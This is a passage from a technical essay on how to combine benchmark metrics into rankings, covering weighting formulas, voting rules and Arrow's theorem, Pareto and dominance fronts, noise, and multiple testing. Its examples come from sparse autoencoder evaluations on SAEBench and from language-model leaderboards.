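Some authors let a formula set the weights, hoping to avoid arbitrary choices. Zhu and colleagues, whose index rates language-model benchmarks, say that automated weighting helps eliminate subjective bias. Their method, CRITIC, gives component $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\sigma_j \sum_k (1 - r_{jk}),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the component's standard deviation after min-max scaling and $r_{jk}$ is its correlation with component $k$.

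While CRITIC rewards disagreement with the other components, principal component analysis favors metrics that move together, because it looks for the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the metrics as possible. Suppose metrics A and B have a correlation of 0.9, D correlates with neither, and all three have the same spread. The formulas then give these weights:

| Method | A | B | D |
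|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Principal component analysis | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| CRITIC | 26% | 26% | 48% |

Principal component analysis ignores D, while CRITIC gives it almost half the weight from the same data. Ignoring D is right if it is pure noise, but CRITIC is closer to right if D is the only measure of something that users need. The correlations are the same in both cases, so no formula based on them can distinguish the two. CRITIC would also give D 48% of the weight if its correlation with A and B were −0.6, as it might be for a metric with the wrong sign.

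Favoring shared variation is defensible if the metrics are imperfect measures of one quality. Even then, the weights depend on how many versions of each test the benchmark includes. Six highly correlated versions of TPP could dominate the principal component, regardless of how important TPP is.

CRITIC produced nearly equal weights for Zhu and colleagues' index, but their checks show that these weights can change without any change in how important a component is judged to be. One component depends on a threshold for ignoring small differences between models. Raising that threshold from 1.5% to 5% of the observed range increased the component's weight from 32% to 39%. The ranking changed little, with a correlation of 0.96 between the results at 5% and at the default of 2%.

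Zhu and colleagues also added noise to the scores and compared the new rankings with the original ones. At the highest level of noise, the correlation was 0.86 using CRITIC weights and 0.84 using equal weights, and at the lowest it was 0.99 using either. They count this in CRITIC's favor, but the difference is small, and a stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. Removing a whole component had a large effect, shifting the 158 benchmarks by 11 to 16 places on average. People chose those components and set the 80/20 split between two parts of one of them, so the formula removes only a small share of the subjective choices.

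### Weights from users

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for testing language models, where users set the weights of a composite score called Dynascore. The score combines a model's accuracy with other qualities, such as speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and the ranking changes as users adjust the weights. Dynascore converts the metrics to one unit using the marginal rate of substitution, a concept from economics for the amount of one good that a person would give up for a little more of another. It estimates this rate from the models on the leaderboard, by comparing how much their accuracy differs with how much their other scores differ.

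In this scheme, the weights are the user's preferences, but the conversion rates come from tradeoffs observed among existing models, which may be very different from the tradeoffs a user would accept. For example, of the two Gemma Scope SAEs, the 65k SAE leads by 0.019 on automated interpretability, and the 16k SAE leads by 0.113 on SCR with ten latents. The observed rate is about 5.9 points of SCR per point of automated interpretability. If we convert at that rate and weight both metrics equally, the SAEs tie exactly, as any two tools with opposite strengths would. The conversion removes the size of the leads, much as min-max scaling does, so only the user's weights determine which SAE scores higher.

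Rates taken from existing tools also go out of date. Most SAE designs score lower on SCR as their dictionaries grow, but Matryoshka SAEs generally don't. Adding a few Matryoshka SAEs to the leaderboard would change the rate and could reorder the older SAEs, even if users' needs stayed the same.

Users can avoid this by stating the exchange rates themselves, in the units of the metrics. This takes more thought than moving a slider, and many users won't know how much SCR a point of interpretability is worth to them. It can also be abused. On the raw scores for RAVEL, automated interpretability and SCR, the 65k SAE ranks first if SCR's weight is below 11%, so its developer could choose 10% after seeing the results and present it as a preference. Fixing the weights before running the evaluation would prevent this.

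## Combining rankings instead of scores

Users who can't say how much SCR a point of interpretability is worth may still trust each metric to order the SAEs correctly. A benchmark can then rank the SAEs on each metric and combine the ranks instead of the scores. This seems to remove the problem of scales, because any rescaling that preserves order (a new unit, a new zero, a logarithm) leaves the ranks unchanged. Combining ranks even works for metrics on an ordinal scale.

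Ranks discard the size of each lead. As *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out, a difference of 0.0001 then counts as much as a difference of 1,000. For the two Gemma Scope SAEs, the 65k SAE's lead of 0.010 on RAVEL counts as much as the 16k SAE's lead of 0.113 on SCR with ten latents. If the metrics have no common scale, the sizes of leads arguably can't be compared across metrics anyway. Size still matters within a metric, because a lead many times larger than the noise is better evidence than a lead within the noise.

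### Mean rank, Borda, win rate and Kemeny

Suppose a benchmark ranks $m$ tools on $n$ metrics, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of tool $i$ on metric $j$, with 1 for the best. The mean rank of tool $i$ is the average of $r_{ij}$ over the $n$ metrics. The Borda count gives a tool one point for every other tool it beats on a metric, so first place earns $m-1$ points and last place earns none. The mean win rate is the share of these pairwise comparisons, across all metrics, that the tool wins.

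$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_{ij}, \qquad B_i = \sum_j (m - r_{ij}) = n(m-\bar r_i), \qquad W_i = \frac{B_i}{n(m-1)}$$

Each formula is a rescaling of the others, so all three put the tools in the same order as long as no scores are missing.

The Kemeny consensus is the order of the tools that minimizes the number of pairs ranked in the opposite order by a metric, summed over all metrics. Three tools have six possible orders, but ten have about 3.6 million, and no known method finds the best one quickly in all cases.

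Karvonen and colleagues combine ranks when they count the metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs come first. There are five out of eight: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs therefore beat each rival on at least five metrics, and would win a majority vote against any of them.

Placing first on five of the eight metrics doesn't guarantee that Matryoshka SAEs would win by Borda count. With seven designs, a first place earns six points and a last place earns none, so five first places earn 30 points. Karvonen and colleagues place Matryoshka SAEs fifth on reconstruction at an L0 below 100, which adds two points. If Matryoshka SAEs came last on the other two metrics, they would stay at 32, while a design with five second places and three first places would have 43.

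The number of wins also depends on how the metrics are grouped. Matryoshka SAEs lead on both metrics for concept detection and on three of the four for disentanglement, but not on reconstruction or interpretability. That is five of eight metrics, or two of four if each SAEBench heading counts as one. The result also holds only for L0 values of about 40 to 200. Above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead, and the basic ReLU design with 65,000 latents does best on sparse probing with one latent.

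### Weak entrants can change the winner

Suppose SAE A beats SAE B on two metrics and B beats A on a third. A leads by two Borda points to one. Now add two weak SAEs, C and D, that trail both on the first two metrics and fall between them on the third:

| Metric | Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| Second | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 |
| Third | B, C, D, A | 0 | 3 |
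| Total | | 6 | 7 |

B now leads, although no metric has changed its ordering of A and B. Each of A's wins over B is worth one point, while B's single win is worth three because C and D rank between them. Borda measures the gap between two entrants by how many places apart they rank, so adding entrants between them widens the gap.

The 65k and 16k Gemma Scope SAEs are in the same position as A and B, with SCR as the third metric. Adding two SAEs that did worse than both of them on the first two metrics and scored between 0.174 and 0.287 on SCR would put the 16k SAE ahead. Training an SAE can cost well under a dollar, so a developer could add such SAEs on purpose.

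This also happens with real entrants. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined MMLU results from HELM, a family of Stanford language-model benchmarks that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. For the subject High School World History, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 moved to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

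Other rules for combining ranks are less sensitive to which other methods are in the comparison. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight of them, taken from voting theory, but omits the Kemeny rule because it takes too much computation. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the four SAEs above.

| Procedure | Who wins | Winner here |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The tool with the most first places | A, 2 to 1 |
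| Borda | The tool with the most points, counted as above | B, 7 to 6 |
| Dowdall | The same, with 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | A, 2.25 to 2 |
| Threshold | The tool with the fewest last places; ties go to the one with the fewest places in the bottom two, and so on | B |
| Baldwin | The survivor after repeatedly dropping the tool with the lowest Borda count and recounting | A |
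| Condorcet | The tool that beats every other on a majority of metrics, if one exists | A |
| Copeland | The tool with the most majority wins minus majority defeats | A |
| Minimax | The tool whose worst majority defeat is smallest | A |

Rofin and colleagues applied several of these rules to the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. On SuperGLUE, Borda and the mean score ranked the same model first, while plurality, Dowdall and Copeland ranked the human baseline first.

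They also built up each leaderboard one system at a time and counted how often a new entrant changed the order of the systems already there. On GLUE, with 30 systems, this happened about eight times under Borda, three times under Copeland or minimax, and never under the mean score. But minimax left 21 systems tied and Copeland six, while Borda left none. A rule that leaves that many ties may pick a reasonable winner but is little use for ranking the rest.

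Combining ranks still requires weights, and equal weights are as much of a choice here as in a sum of scores. Rofin and colleagues looked for weights on the SuperGLUE tasks that would let a given system win or tie every majority comparison, and found them for ten of the 22 systems. The language model T5, for instance, wins if two of the tasks get half the weight each.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. It applies equally with SAEs as candidates and metrics as voters. With three or more of each, no rule that sees only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

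- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent order, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If every metric ranks A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each metric orders those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No metric is a dictator, whose preference between any two tools always decides the result.

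Mean rank, Borda and the mean win rate violate independence, as the example with the two weak SAEs shows. Deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies independence, but the results can be inconsistent. Gordienko and colleagues found such a case in the MMLU subject Formal Logic:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
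| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so there is no majority winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. Kemeny's method always produces a consistent order, but it does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

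Arrow's theorem doesn't cover a weighted sum of scores on fixed scales, because the sum uses more than the ranks. Adding a tool leaves the other tools' sums unchanged, which isn't guaranteed with min-max or z-scores. But someone has to justify the scales and weights.

### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Arrow's theorem shows that problems can occur but not how often they do. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this on 18 existing benchmarks, 7 that average scores and 11 that use win rates. They defined diversity as how much the model rankings differ between tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

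They measured sensitivity by looking for the most disruptive change that, in their view, should make no difference. For benchmarks based on win rates, they took the top 20% of models and searched the rest for a group whose inclusion would change the order at the top the most. In over half of these benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the possible distance. For benchmarks based on averages, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones and looked for the mixture that changed the overall ranking the most. Three of the results were:

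| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move, as a share of the possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 0.86 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 0.72 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 0.33 |

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks based on averages and 0.61 for those based on win rates. Both correlations appear to include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which would make the correlations stronger.

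Whether the random answers are an irrelevant change is debatable. They pull every model's score on a task toward chance by the same proportion, which affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt allowed up to about 99% random answers, so one task could end up with 100 times the weight of another. Anyone who chose the original weights for a reason would object to that. And if all tasks agree on the order, no set of weights can change it, so some trade-off between diversity and stability was bound to appear. The OpenLLM result is more informative, because 13% of pairs could change places even when every task kept at least half of its correct answers.

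Zhang and Hardt didn't include SAEBench, but one can estimate its diversity from Chanin's correlations. If $n$ metrics have an average rank correlation of $\bar\rho$, their diversity measure equals $(1-\bar\rho)(n-1)/n$. This gives 0.54 for the four SAEs with different designs and 0.87 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, slightly more than for OpenLLM. These figures are rough because each group has only four SAEs, but they suggest that a combined ranking of similar SAEs would depend heavily on the weights.

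### When majority votes are consistent

Gordienko and colleagues respond to Arrow by dropping the first condition, because a benchmark only has to handle the combinations of rankings that its metrics produce, not every conceivable one. They look for patterns in these rankings that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948.

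Rankings are single-peaked if the tools can be arranged in a single line, the same for all metrics, so that each metric ranks tools lower the further they are from its top-ranked tool on either side. Different metrics can have different top-ranked tools. If the rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd, majority voting gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions.

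With three tools, the rankings are single-peaked whenever at least one tool is never last, because that tool can go in the middle. In Formal Logic, each model is last on one metric, which makes the cycle possible. In the subject Human Aging, Gordienko and colleagues compare two versions of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. A different model ranks first on each metric, but the older version of GPT-4 is never last, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

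SAEs of one design with different L0 values could plausibly have this structure. Automated interpretability scores are often best at a low L0, reconstruction scores at a high one and SCR scores at a moderate one. Among SAEs with L0 values of, say, 20, 80 and 320, the middle one would then win a majority vote of these three metrics. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' advice to use a moderate L0, although they don't derive it this way. SAEs of different designs have no such obvious ordering. Even with one, ties could make the result inconsistent, because SAEBench has an even number of metrics (eight).

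To see how common the pattern is, Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics. The metrics were four versions of accuracy, plus time and length. The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 pairings of a model set with a metric combination (41%). The next table shows how often the rankings in individual subjects were single-peaked, and how often they gave a consistent majority, when there were three metrics.

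| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 40% | 81% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because the accuracy metrics differ mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer. They rank the models almost identically, so using any one of them would be enough. The third row is closer to SAEBench because its metrics test different abilities. Majority voting still produced a consistent order four times out of five, but the randomly chosen sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets satisfied the conditions less often.

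Consistency was also less common on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Only four met one of the paper's sufficient conditions for consistency, though 40 had a consistent majority ranking anyway. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking was inconsistent. Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting that model in such cases. If no model beats all the others, they suggest a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This seems sensible for choosing a tool, since most users only need to know the best few.

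### Wins smaller than the noise

Ranking counts a difference in scores that is only noise the same as a real one. Suppose 20 SAEs have automated interpretability scores spread evenly over 0.019, the gap between the two Gemma Scope SAEs. Neighbors are 0.001 apart, so an error of one standard deviation, 0.004, moves an SAE about four places. If their SCR scores are spread evenly over 0.113, neighbors are 0.006 apart, and a typical error of 0.008 moves an SAE only about one place. The SCR ranks are more reliable, even though the SCR error is larger in points. The mean rank still weights the two metrics equally, much as z-scores do.

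Noise also casts some doubt on the five-of-eight count. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka lead by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption, but that all designs scored within a narrow range on sparse probing. Chanin, analyzing similar SAEs, attributes most of the variation in probing scores with one latent to the training seed. Without first place on sparse probing, Matryoshka SAEs would lead on four of eight metrics, which is not a majority. Their advantage on disentanglement looks real, but the count weights all five wins equally, regardless of how certain each one is.

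An obvious fix is to count any gap below the minimum reliable difference as a tie and give each tool half a win. *HUMAINE*, a leaderboard that compares 27 language models by people's judgments, also counts a tie as half a win and shows an interval around each model's expected rank. Under this rule, the 16k Gemma Scope SAE's lead on TPP with ten latents would become a tie. Across TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and SCR with ten latents, the result would change from 2–2 to 2.5–1.5 in favor of the 65k SAE.

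When differences too small to be reliable count as ties, two SAEs can each tie with a third but not with each other. For example, three SAEs might score 0.200, 0.225 and 0.250 on SCR with ten latents. The minimum reliable difference between single runs is 0.031, so the middle SAE ties with both others, but the highest beats the lowest. Giving tied SAEs the same rank would make all three equal and hide the reliable difference of 0.050 between the highest and lowest. If many SAEs had close scores, a chain of ties could give even the best and worst the same rank. Counting wins, with a tie as half a win, gives the three SAEs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 wins. This keeps the highest above the lowest, but it also ranks the middle SAE between two others from which it can't be distinguished.

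The threshold also makes the ranking depend on how many times someone ran the benchmark, since more runs turn ties into wins. It is also abrupt, so small differences can change the result. The 65k SAE's lead on SCR with 500 latents barely passes the threshold, and a slightly smaller lead would reduce its total by half a win.

Resampling can measure the effect of noise on the whole ranking, as it can for a composite score. Gordienko and colleagues redrew the MMLU questions many times and recalculated accuracy, time and length. Where the original majority ranking was consistent, its winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, and the complete order stayed the same in 76%.

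In *When Metrics Disagree*, Gul and Bhat (2026) compared Borda with z-scores and five other rules on knowledge-graph completion, in which models predict missing facts in a database. They judged z-scores the most balanced choice over five tests, which included adding 5 to 30% noise to the scores and checking how much the ranking changes when one metric is left out. This result may not carry over to SAEBench, because all their metrics summarize the same thing, how high a model ranks the correct answer.

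### Reporting the spread of ranks

A mean rank is easier to interpret alongside a measure of how much the ranks vary. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that uses 20 metrics to compare 17 methods for explaining the decisions of computer vision models. The metrics fall into three groups: faithfulness to the model, robustness to small changes, and complexity. Klein and colleagues rank the methods because the raw scores have no clear meaning and can be extremely skewed. For each metric, they take each method's median score for every combination of dataset and model, average these medians, and rank the methods by the result. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within each group.

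The table shows three methods on the six robustness metrics for images.

| Method | Ranks on the six metrics | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9, 7, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4, 3, 11, 9, 9, 10 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 1, 13, 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 5.2 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first on two metrics and 11th or lower on the other four, so its mean rank of about eight doesn't reflect its performance on any of them. Its ranks vary at least as much as ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, which would have a standard deviation of 4.9. A user should find out what the two favorable metrics test before accepting or rejecting the method.

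The spread doesn't reveal double counting. The last three metrics measure the stability of an explanation relative to changes in the model's input, output and internal representation. Their ranks never differ by more than one place for any of the 17 methods, so including all three counts nearly the same result three times. If we average them first and then give the four resulting metrics equal weight, Expected Gradients still leads with a mean rank of 5.8, but Guided Backpropagation rises from seventh to second with 6.3, and the lead over second place shrinks from 1.3 places to 0.5.

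Klein and colleagues sensibly keep the three groups separate. They recommend Expected Gradients overall as a first method to try, but for images it ranks last on all three complexity metrics. They suspect the problem lies in these metrics, which treat each pixel separately and penalize explanations that highlight a connected region. Averaging ranks across the groups would have included this questionable result without showing it.

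### Why HELM returned to mean scores

HELM's earlier general leaderboards ranked language models by mean win rate. In March 2025, Xu, Mai and Liang introduced a new leaderboard in *HELM Capabilities* (2025), which ranked 22 models by their mean score on five tests. They dropped the mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and because small changes in a score can reverse ranks. These are the problems with entrants and noise described above. Stanford CRFM, the research center behind HELM, also reports mean scores on its Arabic leaderboard.

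In the first results, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with a mean score of 0.679, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. The tests have between 448 and 1,000 questions each, so the choice of questions alone gives each mean a standard error of roughly 0.007. Readers can tell from the means that the lead is negligible, which they couldn't tell from the ranks alone.

The change also again allowed a test with widely spread scores to have a large influence on the ranking, which a win rate largely prevents. According to Xu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash led mainly because of its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on two other tests. Low scores on Omni-MATH also pulled down GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model.

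Treating a point on one test as equal to a point on another is easier to justify for HELM than for SAEBench. Four of HELM's five tests report the share of tasks done correctly, and the fifth is a rating from 1 to 10 that Xu and colleagues rescale to run from 0 to 1. People may disagree about whether a point of mathematics equals a point of instruction following, but both are shares of tasks done correctly. SAEBench's scores for TPP and automated interpretability lack such a common unit.

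## Reporting a profile instead

HELM could return to mean scores because its tests nearly share a unit. SAEBench's metrics don't, so the obvious alternative is to publish each SAE's eight scores separately, as a profile. The scores alone aren't much help, because a reader also has to know how good each one is and how much it would change on a rerun.

### Building a profile

The profile gives each metric in its own units, with its floor and ceiling. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices for AI benchmarks, including stating floors, ceilings and the score that random answers would get. A score of 0.82 on automated interpretability looks less impressive when a judge who always answers "does not activate" scores 0.71.

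The next step is to run the evaluation with several seeds and give a 95% interval around the mean. The profile should also state the minimum reliable difference, so that readers can tell which gaps to ignore. This table gives both for the two Gemma Scope SAEs, using the means and standard deviations that Chanin published. It leaves out reconstruction, which has no published reruns.

| Metric | Floor | Ceiling | 65k SAE | 16k SAE | Minimum reliable difference, five runs each |
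|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.744 (random SAE) | 1 | 0.852 ± 0.004 | 0.871 ± 0.005 | 0.005 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | Unknown | 1 | 0.800 ± 0.002 | 0.806 ± 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.71 (always "no") | 1 | 0.839 ± 0.005 | 0.820 ± 0.004 | 0.005 |
| RAVEL | 0.5 (no edit) | At least 0.87 | 0.706 ± 0.001 | 0.696 ± 0.004 | 0.003 |

All four gaps are larger than noise would explain. The 65k SAE's latents are easier to describe and its edits are slightly cleaner, while the 16k SAE is better for detecting concepts. Readers can see this without choosing any weights.

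The missing floor shows why floors need to be measured in the same configuration as the scores. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.745 on sae-probes, but the trained 16k SAE in that experiment scored 0.881, far above the 0.806 in the table. The two setups must have differed somehow, although Chanin's list of reductions doesn't mention sae-probes. Using 0.745 as the floor could make both SAEs look much less useful than they are.

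Reuel and colleagues also cite the advice that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%. If that means 0.01 on these metrics, single runs are enough for RAVEL and sae-probes, whose thresholds are 0.004 and 0.008. Single runs fall slightly short for sparse probing with five latents (0.012) and automated interpretability (0.016).

Comparing SAE designs, rather than two finished SAEs, requires plotting scores against L0 instead of reporting a single point. The curve should cover L0 values from 20 to 200, as Karvonen and colleagues advise, and include directly comparable baselines. Otherwise, a new design with 100 active latents may beat an old one with 50 only because it uses more latents. If the L0 values don't match, one can interpolate. For example, a baseline that scores 0.60 at an L0 of 40 and 0.70 at 80 should score about 0.65 at 57, which is halfway between 40 and 80 on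 a logarithmic scale. A new SAE with an L0 of 57 therefore has to score above 0.65 to beat the baseline.

The baseline should use the same language model, layer, dictionary size and training data, and it should be well trained. In the beta release of SAEBench, the basic ReLU design seemed to have less feature absorption than the others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved its training, it had the most. They think the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents, which never activate. A profile that reported the share of live latents would have given readers a reason to doubt that result.

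Changing the language model can also change the result. Hierarchical SAEs had a clear advantage on SCR with Gemma-2-2B, but not with the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

All this takes a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Two designs at five L0 values with three training seeds each make 30 SAEs. At Chanin's rates of about three hours for a short training run and two for one round of evaluation, they would take about 150 hours, or six days, on one H100.

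### Browsers and radar charts

SAEBench's interactive browser on Neuronpedia lets users compare SAEs by sparsity, dictionary size, design and training time. Someone who needs a small dictionary can look only at SAEs that have one and plot the metric they care about against L0. The browser keeps the beta and later results as separate releases, which matters because findings changed between them. Readers still need noise estimates such as Chanin's to decide whether two nearby points differ.

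Radar charts are a popular way to draw profiles, but they distort them. Each metric gets a spoke, and a line joins the scores into a polygon. The eye tends to judge the polygon by its area, which for $n$ spokes with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

$$\text{area} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right)\sum_{i} r_i\, r_{i+1},$$

where the last spoke is next to the first. The area depends on which metrics are neighbors. Suppose an SAE scores 0.9 on four metrics and 0.3 on the other four. With the high scores next to each other, the products add up to 3.24. With high and low scores alternating, they add up to 2.16. The same SAE therefore looks 50% bigger in one chart than in the other. Doubling every score also quadruples the area.

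A radar chart, like a composite score, needs a common scale for its metrics, so drawing one requires choosing a normalization. A table avoids this, as does a separate row of dots with error bars for each metric.

### Pareto fronts

A reader comparing the profiles of many SAEs can shorten the list before choosing weights by keeping only the SAEs on the Pareto front. An SAE is on the front if no other SAE scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. The SAE with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, whatever positive weights the reader chooses, so the reader can drop the rest.

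With many metrics, few SAEs are eliminated. If eight metrics are independent, the chance that one of two random SAEs beats the other on all eight is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.8%. On average, 6.85 out of seven such SAEs would be on the front, or about 150 out of 200. More SAEs are eliminated when the metrics agree. If the differences between SAEs had a correlation of 0.5 on every pair of metrics, a little more than Chanin found among four very different SAEs, the chance that one of two SAEs beats the other on all eight would be 22%. For similar SAEs, where the metrics hardly agree, it would be close to 0.8%.

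An SAE can also reach the Pareto front by luck. Chanin's SAE with the shuffled decoder is useless for editing, but it has the same encoder as the intact SAE, so which of the two scores higher on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability is random when the seeds differ. If those three results are independent and each SAE is run once, the shuffled SAE has a 7 in 8 chance of winning on at least one metric, which is enough to put it on the front.

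One remedy is to ignore leads smaller than the minimum reliable difference. An SAE is then eliminated if another is reliably better on at least one metric and reliably worse on none. This rule would eliminate the shuffled SAE in favor of the intact one. It would keep both Gemma Scope SAEs, because each reliably leads the other on some metrics.

### Dominance over many test items

Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) also works without weights, but it compares tools over many test items and accounts for the size of the differences. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) notes that stochastic dominance is common in fields such as econometrics but scarce in machine learning. Jansen and colleagues later developed a GSD-based front for choosing classifiers, which *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* presents as an "information-efficient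 alternative" to the Pareto front.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, apply it to methods of generating text. They divide the metrics into cardinal ones, where the size of a difference means something, and ordinal ones such as human ratings, where only the order does. A permitted utility function $u$ never gives a lower value to a text that is at least as good on every metric. It also never values a smaller improvement above one that is clearly larger. Method $S$ dominates $S'$ if its average utility over the prompts is at least as high for all such functions:

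$$\mathbb{E}[u(S)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(S')] \quad \text{for every permitted } u.$$

Suppose two methods each write a text for two prompts, and each text gets a cardinal score and a human rating from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Score of $S$ | Score of $S'$ | Rating of $S$ | Rating of $S'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |

$S$ wins the first prompt by 0.3 in score and loses the second by 0.1. The step in ratings from 2 to 5 on the first prompt also contains the step from 3 to 4 on the second. The win is therefore worth at least as much as the loss under every permitted utility, so $S$ dominates. If $S$ had received a 3 on the first prompt instead of a 5, GSD would leave the two methods unranked, because nobody knows whether going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4.

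Garces Arias and colleagues compared human continuations of prompts with continuations that the language model Qwen 2.5 7B generated using five methods. They used two human ratings and one automatic score, and tested the human texts against each method. A place on the front counts as statistically significant only if all five tests succeed. They conclude that human writing still at least matches the automatic methods. The procedure doesn't avoid weighting entirely, because the automatic score, Q\*Text, already combines three metrics.

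This method needs every metric to score the same items, but no text in SAEBench has both a RAVEL score and a probing score. The items could instead be combinations of layer and L0, since each yields a value on every metric, but this would require training many SAEs per design.

Even then, GSD would leave many pairs unranked. The permitted utilities include ones that depend on a single cardinal metric, so a tool with a lower average on any such metric can't dominate. GSD ranks more pairs than a rule that requires a win on every item, but it can't rank two tools when each has the higher average on a different cardinal metric, as with the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

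*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* treats some optimizers as incomparable and examines how the partial rankings vary between test problems. It identifies typical and outlying rankings. For SAEs, this approach could show that a design's advantage appears only at one layer, which an average would hide.

### Noise and selective reporting

Some objections to composites apply to profiles as well. Every metric in a profile is still noisy, and more metrics mean more chances to win by luck. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and each metric has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant lead for it. With $m$ independent metrics, the chance of at least one such lead is

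$$1 - 0.975^m,$$

which is 18% for eight metrics and 58% for Chanin's 34. Many of the 34 are versions of the same test, so the true figure is probably lower. A composite with weights fixed in advance would wrongly favor the new method only 2.5% of the time.

Authors can also choose which metrics to discuss. The developer of the 65k SAE could report RAVEL, automated interpretability and SCR with 500 latents, and the developer of the 16k SAE could report both probing metrics and SCR with ten latents. Both reports would be accurate, and each developer's SAE would score higher than the other on every metric reported. A composite's weights can also be manipulated, but readers can at least see them.

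Work in neighboring fields often lacks statistical validation. Reuel and colleagues found that most of the 24 AI benchmarks they assessed don't report statistical significance. Garces Arias and colleagues report that the share of text generation papers without any statistical validation rose from 57.3% in 2022 to 61.5% in 2024.

Naming a primary metric in advance restores the 2.5% error rate for the main claim. Drug trials do this with their primary outcome. The other results can then suggest questions for later experiments. For SAEs, the metric should follow from the claim, so a paper about cleaner edits could name RAVEL at an L0 of 80. Readers can check that an author chose the metric in advance only if the author published the plan before running the evaluation.

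When several metrics matter equally, one option is to correct for multiple tests. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second below 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on until one fails. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

The two Gemma Scope SAEs can be compared on RAVEL, automated interpretability, TPP with ten latents, and SCR with ten and 500 latents. The gaps on RAVEL, automated interpretability and SCR with ten latents pass easily. The 65k SAE's lead on SCR with 500 latents has a p-value of about 0.034, which would pass on its own but fails here because the fourth-smallest p-value must be below 0.025. TPP has the largest p-value and also fails.

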